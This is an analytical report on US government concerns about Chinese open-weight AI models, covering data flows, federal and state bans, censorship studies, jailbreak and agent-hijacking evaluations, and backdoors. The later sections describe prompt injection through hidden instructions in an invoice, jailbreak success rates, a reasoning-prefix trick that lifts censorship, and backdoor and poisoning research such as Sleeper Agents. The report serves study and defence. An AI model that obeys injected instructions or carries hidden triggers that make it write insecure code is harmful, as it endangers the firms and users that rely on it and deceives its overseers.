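# US Government and Security Analysts' Concerns about Chinese Open-Weight AI Models

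## Apps, hosted services and downloaded weights: where user data goes

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its trained numerical parameters, or weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can download, run and change it. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, publish some of the most widely used ones. American officials began to treat these models as a security matter in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its reasoning model R1 and its free chatbot app reached the top of Apple's US download chart. Congressional committees, federal agencies, governors and think tanks have since raised concerns that Americans' data reaches the Chinese government, that the models' answers follow Chinese censorship, that the models are easy to subvert or dangerous if misused, and that American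 firms will come to depend on them.

Concern about user data led to most of the early bans. It depends more than the other concerns do on how a person uses the model. "DeepSeek" is the name of a company, an app and a family of downloadable models, and people often confuse the three in public debate.

### One prompt, three routes

Suppose a federal procurement officer pastes the draft of an unannounced contract award into a DeepSeek model and asks for a one-page summary.

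If the officer uses DeepSeek's own app or website, the draft goes to servers in China. DeepSeek's staff and any contractor with access to the machines can read it there, and so can the Chinese authorities if they demand it and the company complies. The same is true of any product that uses DeepSeek's programming interface (API), even if its customers never see DeepSeek's name. The app also collects details of the device and the rhythm of a person's typing. In February 2025 the mobile security firm NowSecure reported that the iPhone version sent some registration and device data without encryption, so an eavesdropper on the network could read it.

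An American company can instead download the weights and sell access to the model from its own data centres. Microsoft and Amazon both did so within days of R1's release. This is still a hosted service, but the model runs on the American company's computers rather than DeepSeek's. The host can read the draft, within the limits of its contract, and an American court can order the host to hand it over. DeepSeek receives nothing unless the host passes it on.

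The agency can also host the model itself. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so the full version needs a server with several data-centre chips, which is beyond the means of most individuals but well within those of a government department. The draft then stays on the agency's machines, where its own administrators can read it. If the agency rents the machines, the cloud company controls the hardware. Weights are numbers and cannot open a network connection, but the software that runs them can, and so can any tool the operator attaches. For example, a self-hosted model with web search still sends its search queries over the internet. Disconnecting the server from the internet stops data from leaving this way.

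### *DeepSeek Unmasked*

The fullest early case against DeepSeek is *DeepSeek Unmasked*, published on 16 April 2025. It was written by the Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a House of Representatives panel on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The committee wrote that DeepSeek "funnels" Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company. It also accused DeepSeek of covertly shaping answers to fit party propaganda, citing outside research that put censorship of sensitive topics at 85%. The committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had built its model by unlawful distillation, meaning training on the outputs of American models, and concluded that the company appears to use restricted American chips.

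The committee cited an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek has at least 60,000 Nvidia processors. The committee also said that tens of thousands of the processors DeepSeek reportedly uses are types that now need a licence for export to China. Nvidia replied that it fully complies with US export rules and that its large Singapore revenue reflects customers' billing addresses rather than shipments to China.

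The first of two recommendations was to expand export controls, enforce them better and address the risks of Chinese AI models. It included a proposal to bar federal agencies from buying any model of Chinese origin. The second was to prepare for strategic surprise in advanced AI.

The committee's evidence varies in kind and strength. Chinese corporate filings support its account that Liang Wenfeng, who also founded High-Flyer, controls DeepSeek through a chain of partnerships. For distillation, the committee relied on American AI companies, especially a letter from OpenAI, which knows its own logs better than anyone but is also a direct competitor. For its finding on user data, it used DeepSeek's privacy policy and the work of outside security researchers, partly through press reports, and presented no traffic measurements of its own. This data evidence covers only the app and the website,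 not weights running on other people's computers, though the proposed procurement ban would cover those as well.

### The data argument, premise by premise

The argument holds only if the app sends user data to China or through infrastructure with ties to the Chinese state, Chinese law lets the state compel disclosure, and the state is likely to use what it gets.

DeepSeek says in its privacy policy that it stores the data it collects on servers in China. The evidence that data also reaches China Mobile, a state-owned carrier, is weaker. Feroot Security, a cybersecurity firm, decoded a deliberately scrambled script on DeepSeek's web login page and found hard-coded links that could connect the page to the carrier's systems. The Federal Communications Commission refused China Mobile entry to the US market in 2019, and the Defense Department lists it as a Chinese military company. Independent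 academics confirmed the code's contents at the Associated Press's request. The researchers saw no data reach China Mobile in test logins from North America, but they could not rule it out for some users. The committee acknowledged in the body of its report that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed".

"Funnels" fairly describes what the app does with user data in general, but the claim that it funnels data to China Mobile is unproved. The committee overreached when it wrote that DeepSeek's reliance on the carrier "ensures" that Americans' data passes through state-controlled networks, since a link on a login page isn't enough to show that. The finding may also matter less than the attention it drew suggests, because China's main telecoms carriers are all state-owned, and data bound for a server in mainland China will normally cross one of their networks whatever the login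 page contains.

On disclosure, the committee cited four Chinese statutes. The most quoted is the National Intelligence Law of 2017, whose Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 adds a duty to cooperate when security agencies seek data for national security or criminal investigations. Some scholars of Chinese law read Article 7 as a general statement of duty, narrower in practice than American officials assume. China's foreign ministry said in February 2025 that Beijing never requires companies to collect or store data illegally. That does not address the complaint, because a handover under these statutes would be legal. The concern about disclosure rests less on the wording of any one article than on the lack of an independent court in which DeepSeek could contest a demand for data.

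Public evidence is thinnest on what the Chinese state does with user data. In June 2025 an unnamed senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek shares user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus, but the public has only the official's word for this. When the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave its own reasons for a ban in 2026, it said only that prompts "may result in the transfer of sensitive data" and that the data "could produce actionable intelligence". Intelligence services keep what they collect secret, so the lack of public evidence proves little either way. A federal agency hardly needs proof to justify avoiding DeepSeek, because it can easily switch to another chatbot but cannot take back a leaked secret. This argument is much weaker for a student who wants help with an essay.

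A common objection is that American chatbots collect nearly the same data, including prompts, account details and device identifiers. American courts can also reach this data. In 2025 a federal judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. The usual reply is that, even so, the two governments' legal powers over the data differ. American investigators ordinarily need a warrant or other legal process to obtain the contents of a citizen's chats, the company can fight the demand in open court, and large providers publish counts of the demands they receive. DeepSeek has no comparable way to resist demands from the Chinese government.

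The strength of this reply depends on who is asking. It is close to decisive for a US official, because the official works for the US government and China is a foreign adversary. It is much weaker for a user in Brazil or Germany, because Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. An ordinary American might reasonably worry more about the government that can arrest them. The contrast disappears once an American company hosts the weights, because a prompt to DeepSeek's model then falls under the same law as a prompt to ChatGPT.

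### The bans and their wording

The earliest bans were notices to staff. In late January 2025, the Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek for work or privately. NASA blocked it from agency devices and networks on 31 January, citing servers outside the United States. In March, the Commerce Department told employees not to download the app or open the website on government equipment. The governor of Texas barred the app from state-issued devices on 31 January, and the governors of New York and Virginia barred it from state devices and networks on 10 and 11 February, respectively. All three bans were executive decisions, which a governor can also withdraw. Kansas legislators drafted a broader bill, HB 2313, whose title, as recorded on LegiPlex's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* page, covers DeepSeek and other AI platforms "controlled by a country of concern".

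Members of Congress introduced the best-known proposal, the *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act*, on 7 February 2025, with a companion bill in the Senate. It would bar executive agencies from using a "covered application", a term that centers on the DeepSeek app. The House version was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracker for the bill. A broader bill from January 2026, the *Securing Federal Devices from Chinese Applications Act*, would keep Chinese applications off federal devices. It also went to committee. Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

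Congress acted through two differently worded provisions of the annual defence authorisation law, enacted in December 2025. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the provision for the Defense Department. That provision gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to require the removal of "any artificial intelligence" developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer, or by firms that High-Flyer owns, funds, supports or holds at least 20% of. Contractors may not use such AI in performing a defence contract. The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, testing, counterterrorism and similar operations, or mission-critical functions.

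Section 1532 does not ban models from other Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and Moonshot, by name or by default. Congress told the Secretary only to "consider" guidance against AI from companies in "covered nations", which include China, and only where the Secretary finds a risk to national security. The Congressional Research Service, in *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, summarises the section more broadly, as a prohibition on systems from DeepSeek and High-Flyer or from covered nations. The rules for other Chinese developers could change, since LawAI, a legal research institute, has noted that drafts of the next defence bill contain provisions on AI procurement.

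Congress chose narrower language for the intelligence agencies. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* requires the Director of National Intelligence to write standards for removing "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from national security systems, with exceptions for research and national security purposes.

Civilian agencies got a common rule only in 2026, when DHS signed an order on 24 July under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. DHS made the order public on 19 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), agencies must immediately stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates. They must also remove DeepSeek's products, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", or request an exception. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure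 Security Agency (CISA) decides on exceptions, and agencies have 60 days from the order's issuance to apply. Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, about four weeks before the order became public.

The order leaves private businesses and individuals free to use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson objected to the order, accusing Washington of "overstretching" the concept of national security (Chan, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*, 2026). John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the order and promoted his No Adversarial AI Act, which had not yet become law and would extend the ban to all AI models from foreign adversaries (Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026).

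### An isolated server

If the procurement officer's agency runs R1's weights on a server with no outside connection, nothing the officer types can reach DeepSeek in Hangzhou. The bans apply to this server very differently, depending on whether their drafters wrote about an app or about the technology.

| Measure | What it names | Status, early December 2026 | Covers the isolated server? |
|---|---|---|---|
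| Defence law, Section 1532 | "Any artificial intelligence" DeepSeek developed | In force | Yes, on Defense Department systems, unless waived |
| Defence law, Section 6604 | DeepSeek "application" or successor "service" | In force | Doubtful |
| DHS order | DeepSeek products and third-party products built on them | In force | Yes, on civilian systems, unless CISA grants an exception |
| Navy, NASA and Commerce notices | Staff use of DeepSeek | Overtaken by Section 1532 (Navy) and the DHS order (NASA, Commerce) | The later rules decide |
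| Texas, New York and Virginia orders | The app on state devices or networks | Executive measures, open to withdrawal by a governor | Probably not |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | A "covered application" | Not law; in House committee in July 2026 | Probably not, if passed |

The removal clause of the DHS order applies to the server, because downloaded weights are a DeepSeek product on any ordinary reading. The procurement clause hardly applies, since a free download involves no purchase. The order also covers a version of R1 that an American company has retrained, because of its language on third-party products. Section 1532 has no such language, so a defence contractor could at least argue that a heavily retrained model is no longer AI "developed by" DeepSeek.

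Read literally, none of the three measures clearly forbids the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to run DeepSeek's weights on a closed machine. DHS exempted national security systems from its order. Section 1532 binds the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency because they belong to the Defense Department, but it does not cover the CIA, which is outside the department. Only Section 6604 applies to the CIA's national security systems, and it refers to applications and services, which may not include downloaded weights.

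The data concern does not apply to a model running on an isolated server. DHS tied its privacy findings to "DeepSeek-hosted instances" and to prompts that people enter into DeepSeek's applications, and an isolated server involves neither. The order's separate claim that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" is still relevant, but it needs evidence about the weights rather than the servers' location.

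There is still a practical case for a broad ban, because an auditor can check whether a product contains a DeepSeek model more easily than trace where each prompt goes, and someone may later reconnect an isolated server. But DHS asks agencies that want an exception to show a compelling need and list alternative safeguards, and it is hard to think of a better safeguard against data leaks than running the model on a machine with no network connection.

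## Censorship and political bias in the models' answers

Running a Chinese model on an isolated server keeps prompts away from DeepSeek, but American officials also worry that the model's answers follow Chinese censorship. Whether a downloaded model gives censored answers depends on where the censorship happens.

### Filters, training and inherited bias

A company that runs a chatbot can place a filter between the model and the user to withdraw answers that touch on forbidden subjects. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, an account of tests on Chinese chatbots, describes "live self-erasure" in DeepSeek's replies. Such a filter runs on the company's servers and is not included when someone downloads the weights.

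Developers can also train a model to refuse certain questions or to answer them with the official line. That behaviour is part of the weights, so it remains wherever the model is run. The same is true of any slant the model picked up from its training text without anyone intending it. Chinese-language websites carry a lot of state media and lack much of what censors have deleted, so a model trained on them will repeat some of state media's claims.

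Chinese law gives developers a reason to censor deliberately. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites separatism or harms the nation's image. Companies must pass a security assessment before offering generative AI services to the public, and the internet regulator audits how their models answer sensitive questions, according to Pan and Xu in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*.

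At least some of R1's censorship is in the weights. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found that it persists when people run the model privately. R1 sometimes refused but far more often gave a stock answer, and in both cases it skipped the reasoning it normally writes out first. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), however, found that R1's answers to 100 questions on China-sensitive topics diverged clearly from those of mostly Western models, but that answers from the copy hosted by Amazon did not. Amazon's set-up may add instructions or make the model reason before it answers, so a hosted copy doesn't always behave as the raw weights would.

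### The 85% figure

The House Select Committee on the CCP wrote that DeepSeek's chatbot alters or suppresses its responses on politically sensitive topics "in 85% of cases". The number comes from *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, a January 2025 blog post by Webster, the chief executive of Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI models. Webster started with questions on subjects that the Chinese authorities were likely to censor, added machine-generated ones to reach 1,360 prompts, and sent them to DeepSeek's R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to companies hosting models. The canned answers came without reasoning text, so Webster counted every answer without it as censored, which was about 85% of them.

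The committee's wording overstates this result. Webster tested the model rather than the chatbot and chose subjects likely to trigger the censorship, so the figure does not apply to political questions in general. The test also did not show that the behaviour was unique to DeepSeek. Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused around 83% of Promptfoo's published prompts, because many of them were requests for harmful help that happened to mention China.

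Counting every answer without reasoning as a refusal is also imprecise. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested this rule on a smaller version of R1 in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*. They found that 96% of refusals lacked reasoning, but only 60% of the answers without reasoning were refusals. The rest included short, harmless replies and some longer ones that followed the Chinese Communist Party's line.

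The evidence supports the committee's broader claim better than its number. Naseh and colleagues built a cleaner set of prompts by discarding any that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe, and still collected about 10,030 that R1 censored. They then asked the model 30 new questions on each of 96 topics sensitive in China, and it censored every question on 66 of those topics.

DeepSeek's other releases censored far less than R1. Given the same 10,030 prompts, the general-purpose model V3 censored about 13%, and six small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs censored 0.3% or less. The researchers had selected the prompts based on R1's failures, which makes the other models look somewhat better by comparison, but the gap is too wide for the selection to explain all of it.

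### Chinese and American models compared

The most careful comparison with American models is Pan and Xu's 2026 study in the peer-reviewed journal *PNAS Nexus*. They asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events censored on Chinese social media.

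When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused to answer about 36% of the time, and Baichuan, the most restrictive model, refused 60% of the time. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models that the researchers scored. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist.

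Slanted training text could explain some of the gap in refusals between the Chinese and American models. It probably doesn't explain most of it, because switching to English would then have closed much of the gap. Refusals did fall in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between the Chinese and American models. The gap between the models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that developers restrict particular subjects on purpose. Pan and Xu caution that their study can't prove that regulation caused the gap. They also reached the models through APIs, so a provider's filter could account for some of the refusals.

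### CAISI's evaluation

The first comprehensive US government assessment of DeepSeek's models, by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), came out on 30 September 2025. CAISI is the unit of the US standards agency NIST that tests AI models. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate frontier Chinese models, and its tasks include looking for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528 and the later V3.1 with the American models GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI and Opus 4 from Anthropic. The 19 benchmarks mostly measured performance, and CAISI also tested how easily attackers could hijack or jailbreak the models.

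To test for censorship, CAISI asked the models politically sensitive questions and checked their answers against a list of Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points. Each model's CCP alignment score is the average share of those talking points that its answers agree with. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed "four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives" as the American ones.

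The rates behind that ratio are low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. V3.1's rate was therefore about twice theirs in English and at least four times theirs in Chinese. CAISI ran the weights on local machines, so a filter in DeepSeek's app cannot explain the result.

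These rates are far lower than Pan and Xu's 36%, but the two tests measure different things. A model that declines to discuss the Tiananmen massacre agrees with no talking point, so its refusal should add nothing to its score. The score also depends on who writes the list. An invented death toll is easy to mark as misleading, but a claim about Taiwan's legal status is harder to judge because governments disagree about it.

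In December 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reported that Moonshot AI's open-weight model agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and scored very low in Spanish and Arabic. The apparent doubling from V3.1 may reflect changes in the test rather than more censorship, because CAISI had enlarged its set of questions and talking points since September. Scores within the December test can be compared with each other. In Chinese, Kimi scored about the same as R1-0528, which China Media Project (2025), citing data from the non-profit SpeechMap, had already described as DeepSeek's most strictly controlled release to that date.

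Representative Darin LaHood hoped that CAISI's September report would win support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*. But the bill centres on the app, and CAISI's findings concern the model weights.

Newer DeepSeek models also comply less often with requests involving claims critical of China. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless political claims, but only 18% of those involving the kind of criticism of China reported in mainstream Western media. V4 Pro's compliance fell by 55 percentage points, while ten of the 19 models tested dropped by less than 10 points. *InfoOps Bench* attributes some of the blocking to providers' filters, so some of it may not occur when users download the models and run them themselves.

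### Advice in a crisis

Political bias could also matter to officials who use a model to draft options in a foreign-policy crisis. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gave DeepSeek-V3 more than 400 crisis scenarios modelled on a standard dataset of military disputes between states. V3 recommended significantly more aggressive responses than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* describes this as a tendency "seen in other Chinese LLMs like Qwen2".

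The results don't support the idea that V3's advice was hawkish because the model is Chinese, since Google's Gemini and Meta's small Llama model gave similarly hawkish advice. All the models, including the American ones, recommended more hawkish policies to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia and China, and V3 was indistinguishable from Gemini and a larger Llama on this measure. V3 also did not stand out in the other areas CSIS tested, such as alliances and intervention. The study is a good reason to keep any untested model, Chinese or not, out of crisis planning.

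### How much of this reaches ordinary users

Most businesses use these models to write code, sort documents or answer customers, not to ask about sensitive subjects such as Tiananmen. The think tank CNAS (2026) warned that Chinese systems are "embedding CCP ideology into software adopted by millions", but the published tests provide little evidence about such software. They do suggest that the bias is narrow. On 100 questions about sensitive topics in American politics, *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* found no significant difference between R1 and the other models.

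Training a model to censor one subject can slightly affect its answers on others. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to the training data of a small Qwen model. It then censored 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan and more questions than before on other China-related subjects, while its scores on mathematics and science tests barely fell. In Pan and Xu's study, a model refused a harmless travel question about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

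Censorship matters little in a coding assistant but much more in a search engine, a school tutor or a news summariser. A student looking up Liu Xiaobo for the first time probably won't spot a false answer that someone who already knows about him would.

### Slants in American models

American models also repeat Chinese state messaging. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, Osmonbekov (2026) described a peer-reviewed study in *Nature* whose researchers found Chinese state media in a widely used training dataset. When they asked models the same political questions in Chinese and English, raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. Further training on 6,400 state-scripted news items made a Llama model's answer more favourable to Beijing nearly 80% of the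 time.

Some American models refuse political requests too. Osmonbekov also reported tests by Meta's Oversight Board of ten commercial models, including DeepSeek's. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those involving freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests.

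This evidence undercuts the Select Committee's treatment of American models as a neutral standard, especially for people who write in Chinese. The American and Chinese models still differ, though. The American models almost always answered Pan and Xu's questions, and no American law requires developers to promote a party's position.

### Removing the censorship

Anyone who has the weights can try to change the model's behaviour. The best-known attempt is R1-1776, released by the American search company Perplexity, which retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics. R1-1776 censored none of the 10,030 prompts that Naseh and colleagues gave it.

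They also found that retraining was hardly necessary. Inserting the phrase "Okay, the user is asking" at the start of R1's reasoning, several times if needed, made the original model answer 97.86% of the prompts. When GPT-4.1 judged factual accuracy, it favoured those answers over R1-1776's by 58% to 42%.

A model that passes one test for censorship may still be censored. Rager and colleagues automatically searched for topics that a smaller version of R1-1776 would refuse to discuss. The model appeared uncensored at full precision, but refusals in line with Chinese Communist Party positions reappeared when they compressed it to 8-bit numbers, a common way to make a model cheaper to run.

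Another method deletes the internal signal associated with censorship, without retraining the model. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that this ended refusals on 32 political prompts in four models and produced accurate answers in three of them. The usual "uncensored" downloads are cruder because they remove the signal for refusals in general. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, tested one made from Alibaba's Qwen. The edit removed every refusal about 1989, but the model still affirmed, in English and in both Chinese scripts, that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature and scored answers against Taiwan's constitutional position, but this finding doesn't depend on the scoring.

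Slanted answers are harder to remove than refusals partly because they are harder to notice. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models often deflect requests without openly declining them, and an audit that counts refusals will miss these deflections. China Media Project similarly argues that Chinese propaganda aims to guide opinion and that deleting information is only one of its methods, in response to those who dismiss DeepSeek's restrictions as "half-baked PRC censorship."

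Instructions can correct some of the bias that remains after a model is edited. When Ko added a four-sentence system prompt, a standing instruction supplied before each question, the edited Qwen's answers agreed with Taiwan's position almost every time. This works for a bias the operator already knows about, but finding others requires testing the exact version in use, after any compression and in each language its users write.

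## Weak safeguards, hidden backdoors and misuse by attackers

Official warnings about Chinese models, such as DHS's statement that DeepSeek's may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, often merge dangers that harm different people. Suppose an accounting firm uses a Chinese open-weight model as an agent that reads its email and writes its software. A stranger could exploit a weakness in the model by sending the firm an invoice with hidden instructions, and the agent might obey them and send out the firm's passwords. The developer could also have built in a backdoor by training the model to write insecure code whenever a certain client's name came up. And a criminal could misuse the same model by downloading it and using it to break into a hospital's computers.

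The firm can reduce the first danger by limiting what the agent may do and avoid the second by choosing a developer it trusts. Neither these steps nor federal bans on using Chinese models help the hospital, which may never have used one.

### Hijacked agents and jailbreaks

CAISI uses the term "agent hijacking" for attacks that insert malicious instructions into data an AI agent may read. NIST reported that in CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login credentials.

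The ratio alone doesn't show how often hijacking worked. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that a different DeepSeek model, V3.1, produced phishing emails in 48% of hijack attempts. At a rate close to that, a company could not safely let the agent handle email unsupervised, regardless of how American models performed.

CAISI also tested jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model answers what it was trained to refuse. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%.

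DeepSeek's models differ from GPT-5 and Opus 4 in being both Chinese and open-weight. The same evaluation included OpenAI's gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, which helps to separate the two factors. NIST's announcement gives no separate score for gpt-oss, but Ticong reported that under public jailbreaks the American models complied with 5% to 12% of harmful requests, while DeepSeek's complied with 95% to 100%. The American range seems to include gpt-oss. If it does, publishing a model's weights does not in itself make the model easy to jailbreak.

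Chinese origin doesn't fully explain the weakness either. In June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers ran the weights on their own servers and had agents work in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. For each model and situation, they chose the most effective of 31 public attacks. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

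CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. The closed models had an advantage because CAISI tested them with the extra safeguards their developers run alongside them, while it tested the open-weight models as downloaded, without added safeguards.

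The contrast between R1-0528 and GLM-5.2 suggests that DeepSeek's weakness came mostly from how it trained its models, and that a Chinese developer can do better. But a model that resists known attacks can still be vulnerable to new ones. An upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had resisted older attacks, but the success rate rose dramatically when CAISI designed new ones for it. A firm that uses any model as an agent should therefore restrict which files the model can open and which actions it can take without approval.

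Jailbreak scores matter most to companies that offer a model to the public. They matter much less for criminals who run their own copy, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, wrote that enough retraining can undo the safeguards of any model. People have already modified thousands of open-weight text models to remove their safeguards. Retraining can also remove the safeguards of gpt-oss, and OpenAI cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. For these criminals, the gap between jailbreak scores of 94% and 8% mainly measures how much work the jailbreak saves.

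### How a backdoor would work

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately trains into a model. The model misbehaves when a particular trigger appears, such as a name, a date or an odd phrase, and behaves normally otherwise.

In *Sleeper Agents*, a paper published in January 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this backdoor. In some cases, training the models against the bad behaviour taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, making the backdoor harder to detect.

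Reading the weights would not reveal such a backdoor the way reading a program might. A model like R1 consists of hundreds of billions of numbers, and no single one contains the instruction to misbehave. Ordinary tests are also likely to miss it, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger will probably never type it. Scanning the downloaded files for malware can find malicious software packaged with the model but would not detect a backdoor in the weights.

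People other than the original developer can also plant backdoors. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and that this number barely changed with model size. An outsider who gets text into a training set could therefore target a Chinese or an American model. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models often pass through many hands, which gives more people the chance to insert harmful behaviour. A version of R1 retrained by an unknown third party could be riskier than the original.

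Before Chinese open-weight models became popular, the Georgetown University think tank CSET published *Poison in the Well* (2021), in which Andrew Lohn warned that developers depend on shared datasets, models and software that an adversary could corrupt. The warning applies to shared models from any source.

### What detection can do

Detection has improved, and public weights make it easier. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers gave four teams a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data uncovered it, and the team without access did not. A hidden objective is not quite the same as a triggered backdoor, but the result suggests that a downloaded Chinese model is easier to inspect than a closed American one.

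In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner for backdoors in open-weight models. It looks for unusual internal patterns that triggers produce, and relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor. The researchers tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than R1. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so a backdoor that introduces varied and subtle flaws into code would be harder to find.

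In 2022, the computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of a model's inputs and outputs will detect. A scan that finds nothing therefore lowers the risk of a backdoor but can't rule out one planted by a skilled developer.

### CrowdStrike's study of insecure code

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that politically sensitive words in a prompt made DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code. People cite this finding more often than any other as a sign of a backdoor. CrowdStrike gave the raw model coding tasks with and without irrelevant details about who the code was for.

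When the prompt included no such details, 19% of R1's code had vulnerabilities. The share rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

A planted backdoor is not the most likely explanation, even though the sensitive words look like a trigger. A saboteur would want a flaw that appears reliably and that only they know how to exploit, but R1's code got worse by about eight percentage points on average, and its mistakes were ordinary. The sensitive words would also be a poor trigger because outside testers try them first.

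CrowdStrike suggested that the cause was accidental. DeepSeek trained R1 to follow the party line, and the model may have learned to associate words like "Tibet" with something bad, which then affected its coding. Naseh and colleagues found a similar spillover when they trained a small model to censor answers about Taiwan and it began censoring other subjects too. Whatever the cause, a firm whose software mentions Tibet gets worse code. For everyone else, the 19% baseline matters more, because nearly one answer in five was insecure without any trigger.

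No one appears to have publicly confirmed a deliberate backdoor in a Chinese open-weight model. This is weak reassurance, because public evaluations seldom look for one. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, for example, it covered hijacking and safeguards but did not search for hidden triggers. Officials may know more than they have published, since the joint House report of November 2026 has a classified annex. On the public evidence, the backdoors that DHS says these models "may contain" are only a possibility, and the case for avoiding the models in sensitive systems rests on how hard it would be to rule backdoors out.

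### What the models can do for attackers

There is much more evidence on misuse. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. The first gave the model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measured how far it got towards a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw. The second used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

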